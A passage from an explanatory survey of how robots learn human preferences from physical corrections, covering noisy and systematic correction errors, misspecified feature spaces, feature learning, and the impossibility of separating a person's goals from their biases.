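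Whole takeovers were also inefficient. In 83 per cent of them, the arm made less progress per step than an expert would have, and 30.1 per cent left it further from the goal. The person's individual actions were better than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of cases, depending on the participant. For some people, then, even the weak assumption that a correction improves on the robot's action was true only slightly more than half the time.

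The researchers compared about 40,000 corrective steps with what the robot's fully trained policy would have done in the same situations, and the policy's actions had higher values. Since both succeeded about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, the researchers attribute the difference to people pursuing another solution, such as gripping an object from the left when the policy had settled on the right. Clumsiness would produce the same difference, so these figures alone can't show which explanation is correct. Someone who approaches an object from an unusual side may also be doing well but score badly because the reference policy never learned to finish from there.

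Other researchers have begun to make similar assumptions about more complicated robots. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, treats interventions as a mixture of good and bad data because humanoids are hard to operate remotely.

### Using corrections as hints

Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that a robot should use corrections to choose what to try and the task reward to judge what works. Their method gives the robot a small bonus b for every step taken under human control, on top of the reward for completing the task.

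A simple bonus would teach the robot to value the mistakes that make a person take over, because reinforcement learning passes value backwards from later steps to earlier ones. Suppose the bonus is 0.025 per step, the discount factor is 0.99 and a takeover lasts 20 steps. The bonuses would add about 0.45 to the value of the action that provoked the takeover, almost half the reward of 1 for completing the task. In a small grid world, a robot trained this way came to overvalue every square it had visited and got stuck.

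The researchers prevent this by training two value estimates, or *critics*. The task critic uses only the task reward. The optimistic critic adds the bonus to the current step but takes the value of everything afterwards from the task critic, so it learns to match

r_task + b + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

A corrective action now looks better by 0.025, and the action that provoked the takeover gains nothing. The robot chooses its actions using the optimistic critic and also weakly imitates the corrections. As interventions become rarer, steps with a bonus make up less of the data, so the bonus matters less, although the imitation keeps its fixed weight. Luo and colleagues penalise the step before an intervention and want value to flow back to earlier steps, because this steers the robot away from situations that lead to trouble. Here, letting the bonus flow back would attract the robot to those situations.

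Four human supervisors trained robots with six methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs in total. Q-OIL had the highest success rate and needed the fewest interventions. Luo and colleagues' method did not learn the tasks in the steps available. The six methods ranked in the same order as they had with simulated supervisors that followed the researchers' progress rule, whereas simulated supervisors that reacted to bad actions produced a different ranking.

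One person then supervised a real arm as it learned to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than with competing methods, and the supervisor's effort almost 30 per cent lower. The researchers also used the method on a pair of arms to improve a pretrained vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. After training, the arms put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while the strongest competing method never completed the task. They succeeded in pouring coffee beans from a test tube in seven attempts out of ten, compared with three for the competing method.

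These differences are large, but they come from very few people. The analysis involved eight people, the simulated comparison four, and the three tasks on the single real arm only one. In a simulated test, methods that simply imitate the supervisor were competitive when corrections were perfect, and Q-OIL's advantage grew as the corrections got worse.

Q-OIL can tolerate bad corrections because it has a reward that doesn't depend on them. If a person's way of gripping the bottle fails, the robot gets no reward and eventually stops using that grip. A robot that infers the reward from the corrections has no separate reward to test them against.

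### Errors that cancel and errors that accumulate

Without a separate reward, a learner relies on people's errors canceling out. This works for random errors, which vary between corrections and average to zero, but more corrections don't remove systematic errors, which are biased in the same direction every time.

Suppose a robot's reward has two features, the cup's height and its distance from the person. The person wants the cup lower and doesn't care about the distance. They push 25 times before the robot replans, and each push lowers the height feature by 0.3 and accidentally changes the distance feature by 0.2. Using the all-at-once update with a step size of 1, the robot gives height a weight of −7.5. If the accidental changes are equally likely to increase or decrease the distance, the distance weight is typically about 1 or −1, roughly an eighth the size of the height weight, and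 this fraction shrinks with more pushes. If every push brings the cup closer to the person, the distance weight is −5, which is two thirds of the height weight, and more pushes don't change that fraction.

Random movements can also produce systematic changes in a feature. A person may be equally likely to twist the robot's wrist left or right, so the average twist is zero. But a twist in either direction tilts an upright cup, so the robot measures extra tilt after almost every push. The person who stopped at 50 cm to save effort also made a systematic error, because saving effort always made them stop on the same side of the ideal.

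### Learning each person's habits

Some systematic errors are personal habits. If half of all drivers steer too far and half don't steer far enough, their errors may cancel in data from a large group, but a car that learns from a single owner has no opposite errors to offset that owner's habit.

Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, in *MIND MELD*, measure such habits and adjust for them. They asked people to watch prerecorded drives in a simulator and turn a steering wheel to show how the car should have steered at each moment. A path planner and a controller calculated a good steering angle for the same moments. The difference between the person's angle and the calculated one is the person's error. A neural network learned to predict this error from the person's steering shortly before and after each moment and from a short list of numbers that describes their style.

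The researchers trained the network on 76 people. For a new person, they keep the network fixed and adjust only the style numbers until the network predicts that person's errors on the same calibration drives. When the person later corrects the car on a new task, the method adds the predicted error to each steering angle before the car learns from it. For example, if someone usually turns the wheel too late, the method shifts their corrections towards an earlier turn.

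For 42 new people, the adjustment improved the steering labels on the calibration drives by 37.6 per cent. The style numbers correlated with tendencies to steer too far or too little (r = −0.47) and too early or too late (r = 0.49). Each person then used three methods to teach a car to reach an orange ball without hitting obstacles. With adjusted corrections, the car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as with DAgger, a standard method that treats the person's steering labels as correct. The advantage was larger for people who reacted late (r = 0.36), as expected if the method works by correcting their habits.

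The method relies on people's habits staying the same across tasks, and the test task was similar to the calibration drives. Schrum and colleagues expect people's styles to change over longer periods. The participants were also mostly students, with a mean age of about 22. More fundamentally, someone has to supply the right answers for the calibration tasks. A planner can calculate a smooth path around an obstacle, but not how high a particular person would like their coffee carried. On questions of taste, the method might treat a preference as a bad habit and remove it.

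### Learning from one feature at a time

Losey and colleagues propose a simpler remedy that needs no calibration. In the earlier example, a push that lowered a cup and accidentally tilted it gave the robot weights of −0.3 for height and +0.2 for tilt, so it learned to reward tilt. *One-at-a-time* learning assumes that the person meant to change a single feature and updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, so the weights become −0.3 for height and 0 for tilt.

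The rule is a shortcut for a longer calculation. If a person wanted to change only the weight of feature i, their ideal correction would change the robot's feature totals in the direction

Jᵢ = ∂Φ(ξ_r) / ∂θᵢ

This is the direction in which the features of the robot's best trajectory would move if that weight changed. The researchers model the probability of an observed change ΔΦ as proportional to exp(|Jᵢ · ΔΦ|) and look for the feature that makes it most likely. Calculating Jᵢ takes too long during a task, so they assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. The most likely feature is then the one with the largest change. This works only if the features have comparable scales, since height would show the largest change every time if it were measured in millimetres instead of metres.

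With weights of (−0.3, 0), the robot no longer prefers a spilled coffee, but it doesn't avoid one either, because a low, upright cup and a low cup on its side both score −0.15. The rule is therefore most useful when the robot already has a sensible weight for tilt, since an accidental twist doesn't change that weight.

The researchers first tested the rule in simulation, with a simulated person who wanted the cup closer to the table but tended to pull it towards their own body. This person corrected the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps with all-at-once learning and 3.56 with one-at-a-time learning. The extra corrections undid what the robot had wrongly learned about distance from the person. When the simulated person made no errors, the two rules performed identically.

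Twelve people then corrected a real JACO2 arm carrying a cup. In one task, the robot held the cup too high, and in the other it also held it at the wrong angle. The researchers told participants which rule the robot was using and how it worked, but didn't tell them how to teach the robot.

When both features were wrong, one-at-a-time learning brought the final weights closer to the true ones than all-at-once learning did (p < 0.0001), and it improved both the height and the angle of the learned trajectory. When only the height was wrong, the one-at-a-time rule was better at leaving the cup's angle alone, but it learned the distance to the table less well (p < 0.001). Some pushes meant to lower the cup may have twisted it more than they lowered it, so the one-at-a-time rule discarded the information the person was trying to give.

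In both tasks, the robot changed its weights in the wrong direction less often with the one-at-a-time rule. Participants noticed this and said they had less to undo. But they didn't push for less time or with less force, and they didn't feel more successful at teaching the task. The study therefore supports the claim that the rule reduces accidental learning, but it doesn't confirm the simulation's prediction that the rule would also reduce effort.

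The rule gives up information in return for this protection. If someone lowers a cup and straightens it in a single movement, the robot learns from only one of the two changes and the person has to push again. If the accidental change is the larger one, the robot learns only the accident. For example, a push meant to change only height might change height by −0.2 and tilt by +0.3. The rule would then produce weights of (0, +0.3), which is worse than the all-at-once result of (−0.2, +0.3). The environment edits of Ngui and colleagues avoid guessing which change was intended. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes shrinking the whole update when the known features explain a push poorly.

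### Keeping track of uncertainty

The Kalman filter in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* replaces the fixed step size of both update rules with a matrix K, called the gain, which depends on how sure the robot is of each weight:

θ ← θ + K(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

K = (P + M)Hᵀ[H(P + M)Hᵀ + N]⁻¹

P is the covariance matrix representing the robot's uncertainty about the weights, and N is the covariance of the errors in people's corrections. M allows for preferences that drift. H describes how much the features of the best trajectory change when the weights change. After each correction, the robot also updates its uncertainty to (I − KH)(P + M), which usually shrinks it.

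With a single weight, H = 1 and no drift, the gain is P/(P + N), so the robot takes smaller steps when it is more certain or when corrections are less reliable. Suppose N is 1 and the robot starts with a variance of 1 for the height weight but only 0.01 for the tilt weight, because it already has good evidence that cups should stay upright. The push that changed height by −0.3 and tilt by +0.2 now moves the height weight by −0.15 and the tilt weight by only about 0.002. If both variances start at 1, the weights move by −0.15 and +0.1. This repeats the earlier mistake at half the size, because the filter protects only the weights the robot is already sure about.

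The robot can use its uncertainty to choose what to practise. In the simulations, it had 48 scenes to choose from, with different starting points and different positions for a laptop and a table. It chose the scene in which a correction would reduce its uncertainty most, which tended to send it close to whatever it was most uncertain about. It could learn nothing about a laptop far from its path, since no small correction would change how close the cup came to the laptop. Choosing scenes helped most when the robot already had a good estimate for the laptop and no information about the table.

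Once the corrections have ended, the robot can plan cautiously. Suppose it estimates that crossing the table has a weight of +0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A robot that uses only the estimate will cross the table for the small reward. A risk-averse robot also considers the weights one standard deviation either side, +0.6 and −0.4. In the worst case, crossing scores −0.4 and going round scores zero, so it goes round. Finding the trajectory with the best worst case is hard for a real arm. As a shortcut, the researchers have the robot find the set of weights whose best achievable reward is lowest and then plan for those weights.

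The filter assumes that people aim for their ideal trajectory and miss it at random. It still worked with simulated users who instead moved only the worst waypoint part of the way, but those tests involved only two weights and no human users. A systematic error can leave the filter with a wrong estimate and low uncertainty. The formula for the new uncertainty doesn't include the size of the correction, so a surprising correction reduces the uncertainty as much as an expected one.

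Suppose the filter in the cup example estimates the ideal height directly. The robot's initial estimate is 80 cm, and it assumes a standard deviation of 30 cm for both that estimate and the person's errors. The person wants 20 cm but always moves the cup only halfway there. If the filter doesn't allow for drift, its gain falls from 1/2 to 1/3, then to 1/4 and so on, while each correction reveals only half of the remaining error. After ten corrections, the robot carries the cup at about 40 cm, with a standard deviation of 9 cm. A cautious planner that considered only heights within one standard deviation would search from 31 to 49 cm and miss the 20 cm the person wants.

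## What happens when a correction concerns something the robot cannot represent?

The remedies for noisy corrections assume that the robot's features include whatever the person cares about. Suppose a robot carries coffee over a laptop and the person pushes the arm sideways, away from it. The robot has features for the cup's height and tilt, but none for its distance from the laptop. Because the arm swings on its joints, the push also lowers the height feature by 0.1 and raises the tilt feature by 0.05. The all-at-once update with a step size of 1 turns these side effects into weights, so the robot carries the cup over the laptop again, lower and more tilted. Under the one-at-a-time rule, the robot would ignore the change in tilt but still lower the cup.

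*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar failure. A person pushes a robot's arm away because it is too close to their body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also moves the arm nearer the table, so the robot learns to keep its arm near the table. Its reward space is *misspecified*, because no choice of weights on its features expresses what the person wants. Adding features makes this rarer, but Bobu and colleagues argue that any model will fail to capture the reasons for some human actions.

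### Why a belief over weights does not help

A robot that keeps a probability for every set of weights can still be misled by a correction it cannot represent, just like a robot with a single estimate. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another. Their probabilities have to add up to 1, so when they all explain a push badly, the least bad one gains probability.

Suppose the person can push the cup down, up, away from the laptop or towards it, all with equal effort. The robot considers only two hypotheses, that the person wants the cup lower or that they want it higher. If they want it lower, a push down is worth 1 and a push up is worth −1. A push away from the laptop happens to lower the cup a little, so it is worth 0.2, and a push towards the laptop is worth −0.2. If they want it higher, the signs reverse.

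With β = 5, someone who wants the cup lower would push it away from the laptop 1.8 per cent of the time, and someone who wants it higher would do so 0.24 per cent of the time. Neither hypothesis explains the push well, but the push is about seven times as likely under the first. A robot that started with even odds would become 88 per cent sure after one push that the person wants the cup lower, and 98 per cent sure after a second identical push.

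### Inferring β together with the weights

Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot should infer β instead of fixing it in advance. β then also measures how well the robot's features account for what the person did, which the researchers later called *situational confidence*. The robot keeps a joint belief over weights and β, and updates it after each push:

b_new(θ, β) ∝ P(u_h | x, u_r; θ, β) · b(θ, β)

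When β = 0, a push provides no information about the weights. If the most probable β is low for every set of weights, none of the robot's hypotheses explains the push.

In the example, let the robot start with equal probabilities for β = 0 and β = 5 under each hypothesis.

| What the person does | Belief in "lower" with β fixed at 5 | Belief in "lower" with β inferred | Belief that β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
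| Pushes down once | over 99.9% | 83% | 34% |
| Pushes away from the laptop once | 88% | 51% | 96% |
| Pushes away from the laptop twice | 98% | 50% | 99.7% |

The robot now learns almost nothing about height from pushes that concern the laptop. But it also learns more slowly from a push that is about height, and needs a second downward push to become 94 per cent sure.

Since β and the weights appear only as a product, β values are comparable only if all the weight vectors have the same length. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, the longer 2020 follow-up, therefore fixes the length at 1. It also suggests several ways a robot could respond to low confidence. A robot that shares a task with someone could stop and ask what they meant, while one that receives only occasional corrections could ignore the push and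 carry on.

### Judging a push while the arm is moving

Updating the joint belief takes too long when the weights are continuous and the arm is already moving. The researchers instead estimate β from how efficiently the person changed the features that the robot has. The robot looks for the smallest push, u*, that would have changed those features by the same amount, and computes

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_h‖² − ‖u*‖²))

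Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight of effort. Someone who only wanted the cup lower would not waste most of their force pushing sideways, so an inefficient push suggests another purpose.

For instance, let k = 3 and λ = 1, and suppose the person pushes with 10 newtons sideways and 2 newtons down. A robot that represents only height calculates that 2 newtons down would have had the same effect on height. The squared forces differ by 100, so β̂ = 0.015. If the person instead pushes with 10 newtons down and 0.5 sideways, the difference is only 0.25 and β̂ = 6.

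The robot then converts β̂ into a probability p that its features explain the push. This requires a set of earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers know. The update becomes

θ ← θ + αp(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

When p = 1, this is the all-at-once update, and when p = 0, the weights don't change. With p = 0.1, the push away from the laptop would change the height weight by −0.01 instead of −0.1. The exact value of p also depends on the new weights, so the robot must solve the equation numerically. In practice, the researchers estimate β separately for each feature because people often change several features by accident.

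### Testing it with physical corrections

To collect pushes with a known purpose, the researchers asked 12 people to correct a seven-joint arm carrying a cup. The participants adjusted its distance from the table, its distance from themselves or the angle of the cup, while the robot followed a fixed plan without learning from the pushes. The researchers then used the same pushes to calculate β̂ for robots with and without the feature being corrected. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had that feature (p = 0.0017). When the feature was missing, the pushes still changed the robot's other features enough to teach it something wrong.

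In the main study, 12 participants corrected a robot that carried a cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in two others. For each mistake, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants tried both a fixed and an inferred β without knowing how either method worked. The researchers showed them the desired trajectory beforehand. When the feature was missing, they also asked participants to correct any other unwanted changes.

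When the robot lacked the feature, inferring β brought its feature totals closer to those of the desired trajectory (p = 0.001), and its weights changed less (p = 0.0025). Neither measure differed significantly when the robot had the feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the inferred β (p = 0.0046), but they did not think the robot completed the task or understood their wishes any better.

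Those ratings are expected, since neither version could learn the missing feature. The study supports the claim that inferring β limits the damage from a push the robot cannot interpret. It is weaker evidence that the method has no downside when the feature is present, because a study of 12 people could easily miss a small one. The calibration pushes also came from the same kind of arm and concerned the same features as the test. The researchers say they cannot yet calibrate the method automatically.

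### When a wrong explanation fits

The method works only if the misleading hypothesis explains the push badly. Suppose that pushing the cup away from the laptop lowers it by 0.9 instead of 0.2. Even if the robot infers β, it becomes 72 per cent sure that the person wants the cup lower, and repeating the push raises this to 77 per cent. The robot needs a different correction, such as one that moves the cup away from the laptop without lowering it.

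The 2020 paper reports a similar case involving demonstrations. Twelve people guided an arm while keeping a cup of coffee away from their bodies. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop, but none for distance from people. From one starting position, some of the paths also stayed well clear of the laptop. After one of these, the robot was highly confident that the person wanted to protect the laptop. The robot's confidence was low when other participants ignored the laptop and took the shortest path around their bodies. When all 12 demonstrations were combined, the robot was less confident in the laptop explanation but still slightly favored it.

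The researchers consider this perhaps the method's biggest limitation. The more hypotheses a robot has, the more likely one of them is to explain a misleading push fairly well, which makes the missing feature look like slight noise. A robot with a richer reward space therefore needs more varied corrections to discover that its space is still too small.

The robot's confidence can also be low when it has the right feature. In another test, participants tried to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot had a feature for this. The best path under that feature dropped to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration was inconclusive. The method also cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how the person chooses corrections.

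### Teaching the missing feature

Ignoring a push protects the robot's other weights but leaves the cup above the laptop. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) instead has the robot ask for help when its confidence, β, falls below a threshold. The robot requests demonstrations called feature traces. For a laptop, the person moves the arm from above it to a comfortable distance, repeating this at several heights and in several directions. Ngui and colleagues later extended feature traces to moving objects.

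The neural network φ that learns from the traces gives each state a value between 0 and 1. It models the probability that state s has a higher value than state s′ as

exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Training compares every pair of states in a trace, and the earlier state should have the higher value. It also encourages all the traces to start at similar values and end at similar values. Ten traces of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, yield 7,500 comparisons, although many are nearly redundant because neighbouring states are alike. The robot then adds the new feature with a weight of zero and returns to the push it could not explain, and it can now raise that weight in response.

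The researchers used a real robot arm to compare the method with a neural network that learned a reward from demonstrations of the whole task. In each of three tasks, both methods started with two known features and had to learn about a third. An expert supplied all the data. Learning from traces came closer to the true reward at every amount of data tested, and the network trained on demonstrations did not improve consistently with more of them.

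Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features were much closer in quality to the expert's than to untrained ones. When combined with an expert's corrections, these features also produced better rewards than the network trained on expert demonstrations. But the researchers told participants which features to teach, so they did not test whether someone who has just pushed a robot can work out which feature it lacks. They also acknowledge that people may not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort.

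Traces can also mislead the learner, as happened when Ngui and colleagues placed a cup beside the laptop. The network had trouble with irrelevant correlations in the original experiments too, where Bobu and colleagues had to train it on either positions or orientations because learning from both together was difficult. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to learning from demonstrations. The person first teaches each feature separately, then shows how they combine.

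### A feature tied to the wrong place

A robot may already have the feature it needs but fail to recognise where it applies. Suppose it learned to avoid a laptop that always stood in the middle of the table. If someone moves the laptop to the left, the learned feature may still be high in the middle and low on the left. When a person then pushes the robot away from the laptop, the correction looks like evidence of a missing feature. If the robot learns a new feature, it will need another each time the laptop moves, and each one gives it another way to misread later corrections.

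*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test to distinguish the two problems. The robot shifts its trajectories from before and after the push to where the laptop used to be. It then calculates β̂ for each feature as if the push had happened there. If a feature explains the shifted push well, the robot moves that feature to the laptop's new position. If no feature does, the robot asks the person to teach a new one.

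In the researchers' simulation, a robot had learned one feature related to a laptop and another related to a vase, but not which feature belonged to which object. Someone moved the laptop and then pushed the robot's arm away from it. At the laptop's new position, both features were zero before and after the push, so neither could explain the push. When the robot shifted the trajectories back to the laptop's old position, the push reduced the laptop feature from 20.13 to 18.6, while the vase feature stayed at zero. The robot inferred that the feature that changed should move with the laptop.

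The paper demonstrates this in only one simulated scene, without a user study. The robot knew which object had moved and assumed the person was correcting one feature at a time. A misaligned feature and a wrong model of the person both lower β̂, and Lourenço and colleagues leave open how to distinguish them.

### Using language to find the feature

A person who says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" while pushing the arm identifies the missing feature directly. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a language model uses remarks like this to edit the robot's list of features. If it finds that the current features don't cover the remark, it names a new one and writes code to compute it. It can also broaden a feature, for example from laptops to all electronic devices, and remove features that seem irrelevant. The robot learns each feature's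 weight separately, from demonstrations.

The researchers compared this method, FLEX, with an earlier one that could only add features. They scored the resulting behaviour from 0 for the worst possible trajectory to 1 for the best. In small grid worlds, the earlier method scored 1.00 when the robot only needed a new feature, but 0.59 when it needed to broaden an existing one. They also tested FLEX on simulated arm tasks and in a real-world study where people gave their own spoken or written corrections. They reported that FLEX consistently achieved higher rewards than other ways of editing features.

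The language model has to infer how broadly a remark applies. Someone who wants coffee kept away from their laptop may not mind it near a calculator, and a feature they didn't mention may still matter to them. Demonstrations can correct for an overly broad feature by giving it a low weight, but they cannot restore the weight of a feature that the robot has removed.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, have the robot check its guesses with the person. They study demonstrations in which someone concentrates on keeping a cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy to control the distance. The researchers give each feature its own rationality parameter:

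P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢΦᵢ(ξ))

If either βᵢ or θᵢ is zero, feature i drops out of the formula, so the robot cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the person overlooked the feature or doesn't care about it. The robot looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were controlling them, and uses a language model to pick out those likely to matter. It then tells the person that it is uncertain about, for example, distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account.

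In simulation and in a user study with a real arm, the robot recovered the reward significantly better with these targeted requests than with random requests or passive data collection. The method needs an existing list of candidate features, so it can reveal that a person has neglected a feature on the list but cannot discover one that is missing from it.

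## Can a person's goals be separated from the person's mistakes?

Every method described so far depends on an assumption about how people choose their corrections. In the cup example, the person wanted the cup at 20 cm but stopped pushing at 50 cm, and the learner could recover their goal only because it assumed they had stopped early to save effort. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued that a learner cannot find such assumptions in the behaviour itself, even if it knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

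One way to model a person is as a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, and p is a *planner*, the process that turns a reward into behaviour, including the person's reasoning, habits and biases. The learner can at best know the resulting policy, π = p(R). Even if the learner knows that the person is perfectly rational, several rewards can explain this policy. If the learner doesn't know how rational the person is, every reward can explain it, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π.

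### Three explanations of one push

Suppose a person always moves the cup halfway to 20 cm, such as from 80 to 50 cm or from 60 to 40 cm. At least three pairs of a goal and a pattern of mistakes explain this.

| What the person wants | How they choose | What a helpful robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| The cup at 20 cm | They push until further effort no longer pays | Carry the cup at 20 cm |
| The cup as far from 20 cm as possible | They act as if they wanted the opposite, and push until further effort no longer pays | Raise the cup as high as it can |
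| Nothing | They move any cup halfway to 20 cm, like a reflex | Carry the cup at any height |

The perverse person in the middle row has the planner −p, which Armstrong and Mindermann define by −p(R) = p(−R). When −p receives the reward −R, the two minus signs cancel and the behaviour is p(R), the same as the sensible person's. All three pairs predict the same pushes, so observing more pushes cannot show which pair is correct.

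A wrong choice can lead to high regret. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals, which shows that whatever policy a robot follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible. For example, suppose the robot can carry the cup only high or low, and the person's reward is 1 for one height and −1 for the other. Choosing the wrong height loses 2 compared with the right one. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

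### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Few people would take the perverse explanation seriously, and an obvious way to rule it out is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object.

If a planner and a reward together explain a person's behavior, a program can compute the person's policy by running the planner on the reward. Describing the policy therefore takes hardly more code than describing the simplest such pair. With a few more lines, the program can turn the policy into a planner that ignores its input and combine that planner with a reward of zero, so this reflex explanation is almost as simple as the simplest pair, however complicated people are.

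The same is true of a pair whose reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and whose planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A person described by this pair wants only to make the pushes they make. They already get everything they want, so a robot has no reason to lower the cup for them.

Turning the sensible pair into the perverse one also takes very little code. A program that looks for a function's lowest value is about as short as one that looks for its highest, so we can't tell from a program's length whether the person likes or hates what the function measures.

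The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations like changing a sign are short. Someone could invent a language that encodes the sensible pair as a single symbol, and researchers have no agreed definition of "reasonable" that would exclude it. Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem, because the reflex planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring a simple reward doesn't help either, because the simplest reward is zero.

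However, the proof shows only that the reflex pair is close to the simplest, so the sensible pair could still be simpler. Even a small difference in length could matter, because a simplicity prior typically halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of code. If the sensible pair were 20 bits shorter than the reflex pair, it would start out about a million times as probable.

Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is longer. They point out that it must specify every bias precisely, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. This is good evidence that the sensible pair is complicated, but the behaviour it explains is complicated too. The shortest program for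 that behaviour might contain something like goals and a way of pursuing them. Even then, simplicity would not distinguish the sensible pair from its perverse twin.

### Building in known biases

A designer can supply the missing assumptions by listing the mistakes people are likely to make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting* into the planner. A person who discounts hyperbolically divides the value of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the person prefers $100 today. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 now and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when the 30th day comes.

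In the researchers' main example, someone sets off for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Someone who foresees the temptation takes a longer route to the café. The learner assigns probabilities to many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, foresight and random error, and updates them by Bayes' rule.

The researchers gave the learner three trips, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. It put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59. A learner without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so this result is compatible with an even split. The researchers had only human judgement to check the model against, and they say that finding an alternative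 is a priority.

The method gets around the theorem by assuming that every planner either favours options that seem better to the person or chooses at random. This assumption, rather than the data, rules out the perverse planner and the reflex by giving both a prior probability of zero.

Even among sensible planners, different biases can lead to the same behaviour. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) describes people who stop short of a target, which may be because they believe targets tend to be close or because they mind overshooting more than undershooting. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains a more general result from economics, that without further restrictions, behaviour does not determine a person's reward, beliefs and discount rate. Knowing one of these can help identify another. For instance, if a serving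 player clearly wants to win the game, their choices are evidence of what they believe about their chances.

A known bias can also make behaviour more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

### Learning the biases from data

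The designer's list of biases may omit the one that matters. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A learner that assumes impatience is the student's only bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

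Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data with a neural network. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, but this does not rule out the perverse pair, since a person can be perverse in every task. They therefore added a further assumption, which differs between the two versions of their method. One version assumes that the person is close to optimal, so the network starts as an optimal planner and then adapts to the person's behaviour. The other assumes that the researchers know the person's reward in some tasks. The network learns the planner from those tasks, and the method then infers rewards that explain the behaviour in the rest.

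The researchers tested both versions on simulated people in small grid worlds. The people were optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or one of two types of hyperbolic discounter, and each type came with and without random noise. The learner inferred a reward from each person's behaviour, and its score was the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner earned by pursuing that inferred reward.

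| What the learner assumes | Average score |
|---|---|
| The person is optimal | 67.0% |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| The person is close to optimal, and plans the same way in every task | 86.4% |
| The person plans the same way in every task, and 7,000 of the 8,000 rewards are known | 89.5% |
| The person plans the same way in every task | 2.6% |

Without either extra assumption, the inferred reward was almost useless, but the learner still predicted behaviour well. For an optimal person, it predicted 72.4 per cent of actions in new grid worlds, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that assumed the person was near-optimal. As the theorem suggests, a learner can get better at predicting people while learning nothing useful about what they want.

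Learning the planner also reduced accuracy, because the network could only approximate planning. When the person was optimal, a conventional planner that correctly assumed this recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, compared with 86.9 per cent for the network trained on known rewards. The conventional planner also did better for every biased person who acted without noise, even though it had no information about their biases. But when a person without those biases chose noisily, the conventional planner recovered 8.7 per cent of the reward, compared with 91.4 per cent for the network.

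Later work has largely removed this drawback. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, without learning a planner. On the grid worlds of Shah and colleagues, the network came close to the maximum score for every type of person. It also learned from simulated gestures that reached towards a goal without picking up or placing anything. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82 out of 1 for getting an object to its goal, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward.

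The network could learn even from arm movements towards the mirror image of the real goal, because its training data paired this kind of behaviour with the true rewards. With the sign of every reward flipped, it would have learned the opposite interpretation just as easily. The method therefore depends on someone knowing what people wanted in the training tasks, and on people behaving the same way later. In the main experiments, the simulator supplied 10,000 labelled states for each of 1,280 tasks.

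Researchers can give human participants a goal, as Schrum and colleagues did when they measured drivers' steering habits, but participants may not fully adopt it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with language models, whose choices reflected the broad priorities they were instructed to follow but not the exact balance between them. A model that fitted preferences and decision errors together predicted new choices better than one that assumed the language models pursued the instructed priorities optimally. The mismatch might still have come from how the language models applied the instructions, from uninformative tasks or from a wrong model of how they decide.

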